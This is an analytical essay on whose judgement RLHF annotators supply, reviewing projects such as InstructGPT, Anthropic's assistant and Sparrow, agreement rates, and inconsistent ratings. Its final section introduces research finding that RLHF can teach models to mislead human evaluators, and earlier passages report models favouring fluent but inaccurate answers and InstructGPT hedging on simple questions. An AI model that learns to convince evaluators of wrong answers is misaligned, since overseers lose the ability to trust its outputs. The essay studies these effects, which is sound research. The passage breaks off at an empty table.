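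His political example is harder. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne uses the authority role to decide whether a chatbot should state the winner or refuse to answer, because refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A representative group could therefore vote for the chatbot to withhold something true. Supporters of the authority role can reply that people often have good reasons not to say true things, and that someone has to decide. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) takes a similarly political view. It argues that the main challenge is to find principles that people widely consider fair, not to identify the true moral theory. But it also calls for a process that can cope with widespread moral error. A vote alone can't do that, which is a reason to give voters evidence first.

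Since no role suits every question, Coyne recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities, each with its own annotators, instructions, checks and aggregation. Even "helpfulness" would need dividing, because a helpful answer has to be correct, coherent and of a suitable length. This plan costs more than a single pipeline, but some projects already do part of it. *PLLuM*, for example, reserved controversial, toxic and adversarial prompts for staff with extra training in ethical annotation and safety.

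### Which roles need informants?

Annotators clearly need to be informants in Craig's sense only when their judgements are meant as evidence about facts. Designers who want to know whether a reply about ibuprofen is safe need someone who knows, and they have to be willing to believe her. Even then they could treat her partly as an instrument, because the jury theorem requires only that annotators be independent and right more often than not. Thermometers could meet those conditions too, but an annotator can also object to a badly put question.

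A pollster can treat a respondent's answer as evidence of opinion without accepting that opinion. If a respondent says that the stammer joke is offensive, the pollster concludes that she finds it offensive, not that it is. She is only one data point on the community's views, whereas an annotator who knows the community well and reports what its members think is more like an informant.

If annotators are there to apply the designers' judgement to more cases, the designers learn nothing from annotators that they couldn't settle better themselves. The exception is when the designers want factually accurate answers.

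People can have authority without knowing anything. A voter's ballot counts even if she has never read a newspaper, and the winner takes office whether or not anyone shares her beliefs. If a representative group voted on the ibuprofen replies, the nurse's vote would count as much as the vote of the man who likes long answers. Annotators could therefore be more than sources of labels without being informants. They could have authority as voters do, which would give them more power than informants have, because a government may disbelieve a witness but has to obey an election result.

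### Can a single click be sorted into a role?

A label doesn't record which role the annotator thought she had. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of behavioural science to note that people often interpret identical questions differently. Many projects make this worse by not specifying the criteria. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), leaving them open is especially common with expert annotators, because researchers often feel it isn't their place to tell experts what to consider. The researchers expect the reward model to learn the criteria from the experts' choices.

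Two annotators could click the same button with equal conviction on quite different grounds, so written reasons show more than clicks do. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) reports an experiment on eliciting annotators' lived experience, in which the researchers classified what each written reason treated as evidence. When lived experience was elicited, 50.8% of reasons drew on the annotator's own position, such as a personal episode or membership of a group, compared with 20.8% in the control group. Only 12.5% appealed solely to the literal wording, compared with 40.8% in the control group. Annotators in the two groups were about equally ready to commit to a single reading. The effect was much less certain when the researchers analysed it by participant instead of by written reason (p = 0.041), so the exact figures deserve some caution.

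In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to infer annotators' reasons from their choices. They had GPT-4o judge which of two replies better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs in two safety datasets. Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if at least one principle favoured the rejected reply and none favoured the chosen one. When the principles favoured one reply without conflict, annotators made arbitrary choices 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness dataset and 14.4% in the other dataset.

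What this figure means depends on the annotators' role. If they were extending designers' judgement, and the designers held these principles, the choices were errors. If they were giving evidence, some of the choices may have revealed something the principles missed. If they had authority, they were entitled to choose as they did. Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the researchers had to borrow one from another project. An annotator who went against a borrowed principle therefore wasn't necessarily disobeying her instructions. Some of the apparent contradictions may also be GPT-4o's mistakes.

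An annotator's role depends on how the developer chose her, what it asked her and what it will do if it dislikes her answer. Outsiders can see little of this. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read RLHF both as a survey and as content moderation, which correspond roughly to the roles of evidence about a community and extension. After studying OpenAI's public documents since 2017, they concluded that current disclosure is too thin to assess meaningfully how deployed systems handle a plurality of values.

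### Is the developer's consent enough for authority?

Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over the developer they work for, because organisations can create bodies that bind them, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. This shows that such authority is possible, but a particular developer may not have granted it. Coyne admits that developers seldom consent explicitly, but he thinks one can sometimes infer consent from how they set up the role and word the instructions.

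Asking annotators "Should the system be able to say this?" is weak evidence of consent, because a developer can quietly drop the answers it dislikes. A public promise made before the vote, stating how votes will be counted and the limits of the decision, would be much better evidence. The annotators should also know about the promise, because people who think they are filling in a survey may answer with less care than jurors, who know they are deciding a case.

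Even a sincere promise binds only the developer, but the people who live with the result are mostly users. Steingrüber and Baum ask what could justify imposing values on users, and they focus on coercion more than authority. In one of their examples, an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of the values its makers gave it. They think this coerces the user only if she can't easily buy meat some other way, for instance because everyone has to shop through that assistant. If she can use a different assistant, she is no worse off than a customer of a vegan supermarket.

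A representative panel gives users more of a say than the designers' consent does, but Steingrüber and Baum point out that in any democratic procedure, someone has to choose the voting rule and decide who takes part. Some of the people affected may reasonably reject those choices. A chatbot with users in many countries also has no obvious population for the panel to represent. Coyne's account requires the developer's consent. That consent can make a panel's decisions binding on the developer, but it doesn't by itself make them legitimate for everybody else. How much this matters depends on how easily users can switch to another chatbot.

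### Who settles conflicts between qualities?

Separate pipelines produce separate scores, and something has to combine them. Suppose one reward model scores replies for helpfulness and another for inoffensiveness, and the developer adds the scores together using a weight w between 0 and 1:

total = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × inoffensiveness

Reply A scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for inoffensiveness, and reply B scores 0 and 1. Each reply's total gives helpfulness a weight of w and inoffensiveness a weight of 1 − w. If w is 0.4, B wins by 0.6 to 0.2. If w is 0.6, A wins by 0.8 to 0.4. Even if the annotators scored both qualities perfectly, whoever sets w decides which reply the training favours.

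Coyne acknowledges this problem and replies that a single pipeline has it too, because one overall score already contains a weighting. Buyl and colleagues' results support him. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, annotators' choices set a rough order of priorities. They tended to favour rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism over being helpful or protecting free speech, though no principle took priority in every conflict. Annotators of the other dataset gave separate verdicts on helpfulness and safety as well as an overall preference. The priorities behind their overall choices looked slightly closer to those behind their helpfulness verdicts than to those behind their safety verdicts, but the difference was small compared with the margin of error.

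Coyne suggests asking whether the weighting itself calls for extension, evidence or authority. This is consistent, but someone still has to choose which of these roles applies, and in practice that will be the developer. By his own criteria, a trade-off between helpfulness and offence often looks like a question that reasonable people disagree on and no standard settles, which leaves the designers or a representative group to decide it.

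Steingrüber and Baum describe ways to share such decisions by dividing the work into identifying the relevant considerations, judging how strong each one is and combining them. The public could supply the considerations, for example, while experts add any that are missing or veto particular ones. The same division could work for the weights. Few people have a view on whether w should be 0.4 or 0.6, so voters would need to compare actual replies produced under each setting, such as two versions of a best man's speech, and most could say which they would rather hear.

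## Which roles have published training projects given their annotators?

Developers seldom say which role they have chosen, but an outsider can often infer it from how they select, instruct and check their annotators. Coyne did this for several early papers, including those on two OpenAI projects about writing style and summaries, OpenAI's InstructGPT, an assistant built at Anthropic, and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. These projects date from 2019 to 2022 and their models are obsolete, but developers described their annotators more fully then than most have since. What the researchers reported supports some of Coyne's inferences better than others.

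### Learning the researchers' taste

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Scale AI supplied the annotators, who saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The written instructions were only a few lines long. A good summary, for example, had to be useful, accurate and understandable on its own. To convey the rest, the researchers labelled about 100 comparisons themselves as examples for the annotators. Someone who learns a task this way learns how the researchers choose, so Coyne has good reason to call it extension.

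Most annotators learned the researchers' preferences indirectly. Scale AI first taught the task to a few trusted annotators. When several of them agreed on an item, Scale AI mixed it into the freelancers' ordinary work as a test. It filtered out freelancers who did badly on these tests, and only sometimes compared answers with the researchers' own labels.

Ziegler and colleagues later measured how closely their annotators' choices matched their own. Two of them labelled 100 items that five annotators had also answered. On the cheerful stories, two authors picked the same option 62% of the time, and an author and an annotator did so 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An annotator who imitated one author perfectly should have matched another author about 62% of the time, so the annotators fell well short of reproducing the authors' judgement.

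On the Reddit summaries, annotators agreed with each other more often than with the researchers (46% against 38%), although the margins of error are wide. The annotators may have shared a standard of their own. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the original text, and annotators preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers saw a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality annotators were judging, perhaps because copying is quick to check for.

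Their other, kinder explanation was that they had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and that copied sentences are usually accurate. When they checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with eight from a model trained on human-written summaries. The annotators' preference for copying was a failure because the researchers wanted annotators to share their own taste, but they could have treated it as a finding if they had hired annotators for evidence about what makes a good summary.

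In the same project, annotators could see a problem that they had no way to report. A coding error reversed the reward, so the model learned to produce what annotators rated worst, which was sexually explicit text. Each correct low rating pushed the model further in the wrong direction. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that future projects let any annotator stop a training run, as Toyota's Andon cord lets a factory worker halt production.

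Nisan Stiennon and several of the same colleagues returned to summaries in 2020. Coyne quotes their aim of producing summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments", which is a plain statement of extension. Stiennon's team recruited annotators through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a review of 95 papers by Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023). When Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, they followed the Stiennon team's practice of working closely with annotators throughout the project.

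### Whose preferences did InstructGPT learn?

Coyne's main evidence that InstructGPT used extension is Ouyang and colleagues' statement that they are "aligning to our preferences". This is only one of four points they make about whose preferences shaped the model. First, the annotators' own preferences and written answers supplied the data. Second, the researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in the chat room. Third, OpenAI's customers chose the prompts. Fourth, these customers did not represent everyone the model might affect. Ouyang and colleagues add that they do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

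The screening test supports Coyne better than that sentence does. Candidates had to do well on four measures:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings;
- agreement with the researchers' rankings of answers;
- the quality of their own answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7;
- their account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech.

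The researchers set flexible cut-offs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They included the last measure because they wanted a team that could collectively spot sensitive content in many areas, but they could not legally hire by demographic group.

Once hired, annotators did more than imitate the researchers. They had to infer what the writer of a prompt wanted, which is closer to giving evidence about that person. For borderline cases in the final evaluation, the instructions appealed to the annotators' own preferences and told them to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

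The researchers told annotators to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions with clear answers.

### Anthropic's 20 prolific workers

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They first recruited US-based Mechanical Turk workers who held the site's "master" qualification. About 20 of the most prolific had produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers decided which of these to keep by reading their conversations with the model for sophistication and variety. They vetted workers from Upwork in a similarly light way. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter anyone by agreement.

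Coyne classes this as evidence, and the paper partly supports him. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge answers well, and they hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. But they also had reasons that have little to do with what annotators know. They wanted to test a training method, not to define the two words, and spot-checking an annotator's writing was simpler than checking her labels. Leaving annotators to their own judgment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a developer believes them.

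The phrase also overstates the size of the crowd, because workers chose between replies in their own conversations and each pair normally had only one judge. Other people's judgements could correct a mistake only indirectly, when the reward model generalised from similar cases.

The annotators' choices were weak evidence on matters of fact. Bai and colleagues told them that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only honest answers, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Annotators often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. The reward model trained on their choices scored a fluent, inaccurate account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". The researchers wrote both answers, and they note that the inaccurate one was probably unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

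Some annotators acted as informants about the job itself. They reported that one type of model responded more slowly, which reduced their earnings, and the researchers raised the pay.

### Were Sparrow's annotators giving evidence?

DeepMind's Amelia Glaese and colleagues (2022) asked annotators whether Sparrow had broken particular rules, such as those against threatening statements or financial advice. Coyne treats this as evidence, because whether a reply breaks a rule sounds objective.

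Coyne's classification of Sparrow is his least convincing. The designers decided that a chatbot shouldn't give financial advice, and annotators who apply that decision to new replies are extending it. Coyne himself says that asking what best fits company policy suggests extension. He also says of a later method, in which an AI model applies written principles, that choosing the principles is extension while applying them supplies evidence. The same division would suit Sparrow. The designers wrote the rules, but they might still learn from an annotator that a phrase they thought harmless is a threat where she lives, and it would then matter whether they let her answer stand.

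None of these five projects gave annotators authority. Coyne finds that role in other work, such as "jury learning", which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. Their system predicts how each annotator would label an item and lets the person running it choose which groups make up the jury, and in what proportions. This makes it explicit who decides, but the person running the system keeps most of the control, because she can pick another jury if she dislikes the verdict.

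### Who agreed with whom?

Agreement rates mean little without knowing who is being compared. The last column below corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, assuming that guessers pick each option equally often. This makes choices among four options roughly comparable with choices between two.

| Project | Parties compared | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful stories, 2019 | Two authors | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
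| | Author and annotator | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two annotators | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two authors | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| | Author and annotator | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two annotators | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Summaries, 2020 | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two screened annotators | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two unscreened annotators | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Researcher and annotator | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

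The figure for the 2020 summaries is the one Ouyang and colleagues cite. The 2019 figures come from an appendix to Ziegler and colleagues' paper. The body of the paper gives 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and annotators, but the appendix, which explains the estimates, gives them as agreement between pairs of annotators.

Anthropic's 63% is the rate of agreement between annotators and researchers, and the test OpenAI used to select annotators also measured agreement with researchers. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make a similar mistake by describing both as agreement among annotators. The distinction affects how readers interpret the annotators' role, because disagreement among annotators may only reflect carelessness, while disagreement with researchers may mean that annotators know something the researchers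 don't.

The InstructGPT annotators who had passed the screening test agreed with each other slightly less than those who had never taken it. Screening doesn't seem to have made annotators' judgments more alike, though it may have helped in other ways, such as in spotting harmful content.

OpenAI also tracked both kinds of agreement for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions by searching the web. The researchers completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every annotator. Annotators matched the researchers 74% of the time and each other 73% of the time. These rates are consistent with the annotators having learned to choose as the researchers did, but both groups could also have been responding to the same good and bad features in the answers. The project had 56 contractors, and the five most productive supplied about half the data.

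### When parts of a project conflict

Coyne describes three ways a project can confuse the roles. In the first, which he calls *self-defeat*, one part of a project undermines another, as when a pollster removes respondents because of their answers.

He finds a minor case in InstructGPT. Since the project as a whole used extension, he thinks it was inconsistent to test candidates on flagging sensitive speech and to ask which groups they knew about, because both suggest a search for evidence. He is right about the question but not about the flagging test, because the researchers marked it against their own labels. The test instead conflicts with what Ouyang and colleagues say they wanted, which was annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. A candidate who recognised an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it.

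Coyne's other example is Anthropic's channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. He says the researchers used it to discuss hard cases and so diluted the annotators' judgements with their own. Bai and colleagues, describing their recruitment, say the channel was for checking that pay was fair and letting workers report problems. Coyne's objection would apply if those problems included how to judge difficult replies. It fits the InstructGPT chat room better, because the researchers there answered questions about edge cases. But a project that uses extension has good reason to answer such questions.

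### When instructions are vague

The second failure Coyne describes, *fragmentation*, occurs when instructions don't make clear whose standard annotators should apply. Some annotators then follow company policy, some follow their own views, and some follow their idea of what the public thinks, so the reward model learns from a mixture of standards. His example is the InstructGPT instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless".

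That line comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, so it did not govern the labels that trained the reward model. It also introduces a page of guidance that defines each of the three words with examples and explains when to prefer an answer that is much more helpful but slightly less truthful, with an exception for high-stakes subjects such as medical or legal advice. All 19 annotators who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Coyne could reply that annotators might apply different standards without noticing, and a survey can't rule that out. Still, the instructions were much less vague than the line he quotes.

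In the same project, the researchers at first asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped this vague question because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use the output, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content.

*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human judgements about safety, records fragmentation more clearly. Seventy full-time crowdworkers judged whether answers to harmful questions were harmless, but they and the researchers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer could count as harmless and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers blamed their own overly simple criteria. They discussed the annotators' questions almost daily, while a quality control team reviewed the work against the researchers' standards and accepted a batch only if agreement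 reached 90%. Over two months, agreement rose from between 60% and 70% to around 90%. The project resolved the confusion by treating the annotators as an extension of the researchers' judgement. The increase shows that the annotators had learned the researchers' standards, but it doesn't show that those standards were right on subjects such as gun control.

Asking about one quality at a time also improves agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 66.5% of the time about which was safer. When they gave a single overall preference, agreement was 61.7%. Their agreement with the researchers was also higher when the questions were separate. This supports Coyne's advice to divide annotation by quality.

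Low agreement among annotators doesn't show that confusion about their role caused it, because weighing helpfulness against safety is hard even for someone who knows exactly whose standard to use. In their 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues were applying their own standard, so they can hardly have misunderstood their role, and they still disagreed on nearly four items in ten. They blamed the need to trade off accuracy, grammar and coverage, which makes consistent labelling difficult for any honest judge. Coyne says only that fragmentation may partly explain low agreement, which is still possible.

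### Who answers for the result?

The third failure, *misattribution*, occurs when a developer's public account of its annotators doesn't match what it did. Coyne considers this especially serious because the evidence and authority roles shift some responsibility away from the developer. A developer that claims either role for its annotators while keeping control appears to share responsibility it has kept.

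Suppose a company advertises that nurses judged its chatbot's answers about medicines, but doesn't mention that it checked their judgements against its own gold labels and removed the nurse who rejected a cheerful answer about ibuprofen. If a patient then comes to harm, the company can cite the nurses in its defence, although it had decided in advance which judgements it would accept.

Coyne shows that developers could escape blame in this way, but he doesn't identify one that has. The early papers are fairly candid. Ouyang and colleagues object to describing such training as alignment with "human preferences". They say that they aligned their model to a particular set of paid annotators, whose choices depended on the instructions, the setting of a paid job and who was paying. This is nearly the opposite of misattribution. Bai and colleagues reported a low rate of agreement that they could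 have left out.

Almost all the language model projects that Kirk and colleagues reviewed used crowdworkers for training, evaluation or both, and at least 13 also relied on their own authors for tasks such as writing prompts or judging results. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers who did none of these tasks could still influence the feedback by writing the guidelines. When a developer reports that "people preferred" a model's answers, readers can't see the researchers' role unless the developer also publishes what it asked those people.

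### What can outsiders check now?

Anthropic's public account of its annotators has become much less detailed since 2022. A reader of its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 can't tell whether a crowdworker who disagrees with Anthropic's researchers would lose work or change the researchers' minds. D'Alonzo and colleagues found that OpenAI also disclosed little, which leaves similar questions open.

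Some smaller projects still publish enough to classify their annotators' roles. *PLLuM* selected annotators both for matching gold labels, which suggests extension, and for knowing the domain, which suggests evidence. *Skywork-Reward-V2* let annotators use a search engine, which makes sense if the goal was to learn which answer was correct.

Developers may have ordinary reasons for saying less, such as protecting methods that competitors could copy or keeping test questions secret. But they could reveal the annotators' role without publishing test questions. They would need to report how often designers overruled annotators, how many annotators they removed for disagreeing, and how often an annotator's objection led them to change a label or guideline. Even the early papers contain little of this information. Bai and colleagues report only that they banned "a small number" of workers, and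 Ouyang and colleagues report only that they amended confusing or inconsistent instructions.

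## Do annotators' answers reflect settled preferences or knowledge?

A developer who overrules an annotator loses information only if she had some to give. He can learn from her what she likes only if she has a preference, and whether a reply is true only if she knows or can find out. She can still click a button when she has no such preference or knowledge, and the label will look like any other.

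### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers met this problem long before chatbots, and Ghafouri and colleagues draw on their work. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were so weakly related that many respondents might as well have chosen at random. An answer from someone who holds no view on the question is called a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and even well-informed people give them on questions they have never thought about. The pattern of responses changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

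Other people do form a preference, but only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher value on the one they had turned down. Similarly, an annotator may sincerely find the same cautious reply on a controversial subject balanced one day and evasive the next.

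Ghafouri's team sorts annotators' answers into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people talked to chatbots and scored the replies out of 100. In each, one person scored the same reply more than once.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
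| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

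To check whether an annotator has a settled preference, a developer can show her the same item again later, reword it, swap the order of the two replies, or compare her answers on different items that involve the same value. An annotator with a settled preference should pass all four tests, but so will one who consistently misreads the question. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can be consistent. The developer would need interviews, or statistical comparisons between groups, to notice that they interpret the word differently.

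### How often do people contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave the same reply two scores at least 15 points apart. The model and prompt were also the same in each case, and the average gap was 35 points. They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

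The researchers acknowledge that these figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because they looked only at cases where the scores conflicted. They also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classified as non-attitudes all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like, and seven of the eight factual cases, but none of the 18 cases about matters of opinion, contested values or set tasks such as writing a story. This doesn't fit well with their main worry that people lack real preferences on value-laden questions. On those questions, the PRISM annotators mostly seemed to have reasons, though their reasons changed from one time to the next.

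Even the person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have found it acceptable every time but not known what score an acceptable greeting should get. Most preference training avoids this problem because it uses comparisons instead of scores. Ghafouri's team accepts that choosing between two concrete replies can be a more direct task than those survey researchers usually study, and that many such choices probably reflect stable preferences.

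The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56% of the pairs with similar prompts. But similar prompts can have quite different replies. Of 135 conflicting pairs with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 70, the replies differed, so the different scores don't show that the annotator was inconsistent.

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri's team picked out seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. On those three pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

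People rarely contradicted themselves on a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, where 5% gave answers more than 30 points apart. The figure was 24% on the reactor pair and 22% on a pair about finding security flaws in software. Most people can't tell how dangerous an answer on either of these technical subjects would be, so a lack of knowledge may explain some of the apparent instability in their preferences.

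The average ratings for the two software prompts were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3, because individuals contradicted themselves in both directions and the differences cancelled out. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and hiring more annotators like these would not remove that gap.

In each of the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly more harmful, but in 8% of cases an annotator rated it more than 15 points *less* harmful than the other. The researchers interpret these answers as likely non-attitudes. Both prompts in one pair asked which household objects people use to injure themselves, but one explained that the writer wanted to avoid the risks. The researchers expected the explanation to lower the rating, but an annotator who suspected a cover story could sensibly raise it. A single researcher decided the "right" order for every pair, which the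 paper lists as a limitation.

### What did the filter remove?

According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average harm ratings by 13.2 points. How much this matters depends on how the researchers defined inconsistency.

They didn't use repeated questions for this. Three AI models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept a theme only where all three models agreed. For each annotator who had rated at least five prompts on a theme, they calculated a ratio:

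inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings of the same size

A ratio far below 1 means that her ratings vary much less within a theme than they do overall, which the researchers take as evidence of a stable preference. They take a ratio near 1 as a sign that her preferences are weak or absent.

The ratio measures how widely an annotator's ratings spread within a theme, and a wide spread can come from confusion or from telling the prompts apart. Suppose that five prompts about self-harm range from a request for a helpline to a request for a method. One annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives a variance of 800. If random sets of five of her ratings also have an average variance of 800, her ratio is 1. Another annotator rates all five prompts 90, so his variance and ratio are both zero, the most consistent result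 possible. Yet she may have read each prompt carefully while he reacted to the subject.

Ghafouri and colleagues then split the annotators at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by less than this, although the paper's introduction presents the full 13.19 points as the effect of filtering. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, the increase would be half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

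The researchers simulated verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and counting the prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how 18.6% follows from these counts. It also doesn't compare them with the effect of dropping a random half of the annotators, which would probably change some close verdicts too.

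It is unclear whether the filter removed noise or people with conflicted but real views. The researchers found a strong negative correlation (−0.65) between an annotator's ratio and average harm rating, and concluded that unstable annotators are more permissive. The measure itself could produce part of this correlation. Someone who rates every prompt that touches on self-harm near 100 will have a high average and a narrow spread, while someone who makes exceptions will have a lower average and a wider spread. The filter may therefore have selected for strictness more than stability. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so the researchers found no obvious group of bad annotators to screen out. They also say nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

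Repeating questions would be a better test, and the paper recommends doing so routinely. A project would show each annotator 5–8% of her items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In the paper's example, 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. If an annotator changes her answer, the developer can also ask her why, which gives information that a ratio can't.

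How a researcher should treat an annotator's changed answer depends on the annotator's role. If the researcher is conducting a poll, it should include people who are torn, because leaving them out would make the community look more decided than it is. If the annotator has the authority to decide the question, she may change her mind, as voters do between elections. But if the researcher asked her about a fact and she gave contradictory answers, one of them must be wrong.

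### Does it average out?

Many developers would reply that unsettled answers do little harm in large numbers, which is true if the answers are random. Suppose that half the annotators comparing replies A and B have a view, and that 90% of that half prefer A. If the other half choose at random, A is chosen 70% of the time (45% + 25%). The reward model learns a score gap equal to the log odds of those choices. The random answers shrink this gap from 2.20 to 0.85, but A still scores higher.

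Now suppose that everyone without a view picks the longer reply, which is B. A then receives only 45% of the choices, and the reward model learns to score B higher. The outcome depends on how people choose when they don't know which reply is better, and a good deal of evidence suggests they rely on how a reply sounds.

### Mistakes that annotators miss

A settled answer can still be a wrong one. Suppose that an annotator answers a set of true-or-false questions twice, has forgotten her first answers, and has a probability p of being right each time. The chance that her two answers to a question match is:

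p² + (1 − p)²

If an annotator has a 90% chance of answering a two-option question correctly each time she sees it, and her answers are independent, two of them will match 82% of the time. The match rate is the same if her chance of being correct is only 10%. Repeating questions therefore sets a ceiling on how accurate she can be, but distinguishing an expert from someone with a firm misconception requires an independent check on the answers.

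In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers hired through Prolific to judge 900 outputs from models that are now obsolete. Some workers rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. Others marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so training a model on those scores would have discouraged refusals more than factual errors.

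Hosking and colleagues also included outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge factuality regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form a quick overall impression of a reply, which then influences their other judgements.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to answer either assertively or cautiously, hid these instructions from the annotators, and then checked a sample of the outputs themselves.

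| Tone of the reply | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Assertive replies contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in them. Cautious replies contained fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers' error counts for these replies were also much closer to the authors' own.

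Part of the gap comes from aggregation. About four people judged each output and the researchers kept the majority verdict, so the figures omit errors that only one of them noticed. Some crowdworkers may have known more than the table shows. They also had little time to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, as instructed. The pay was 60 pence for a pair of outputs and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes a pair.

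More assertive replies also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues couldn't say whether the tone raised the scores or better replies happened to sound more assertive. They found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same level of quality. Because the two models differed in other ways, they treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

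### Does training teach models to convince people?

If annotators reward replies that sound right, a model could learn to write convincing replies that are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing people's judgements of a model's answers before and after RLHF. In a reading task, a small version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another small model wrote code to solve a problem. The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model built for this kind of task and the other using a reward model built from general preference data.

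The researchers recruited 35 fluent readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes for each judgement, and the programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgements mistaken, before → after RLHF |
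|---|---|---|
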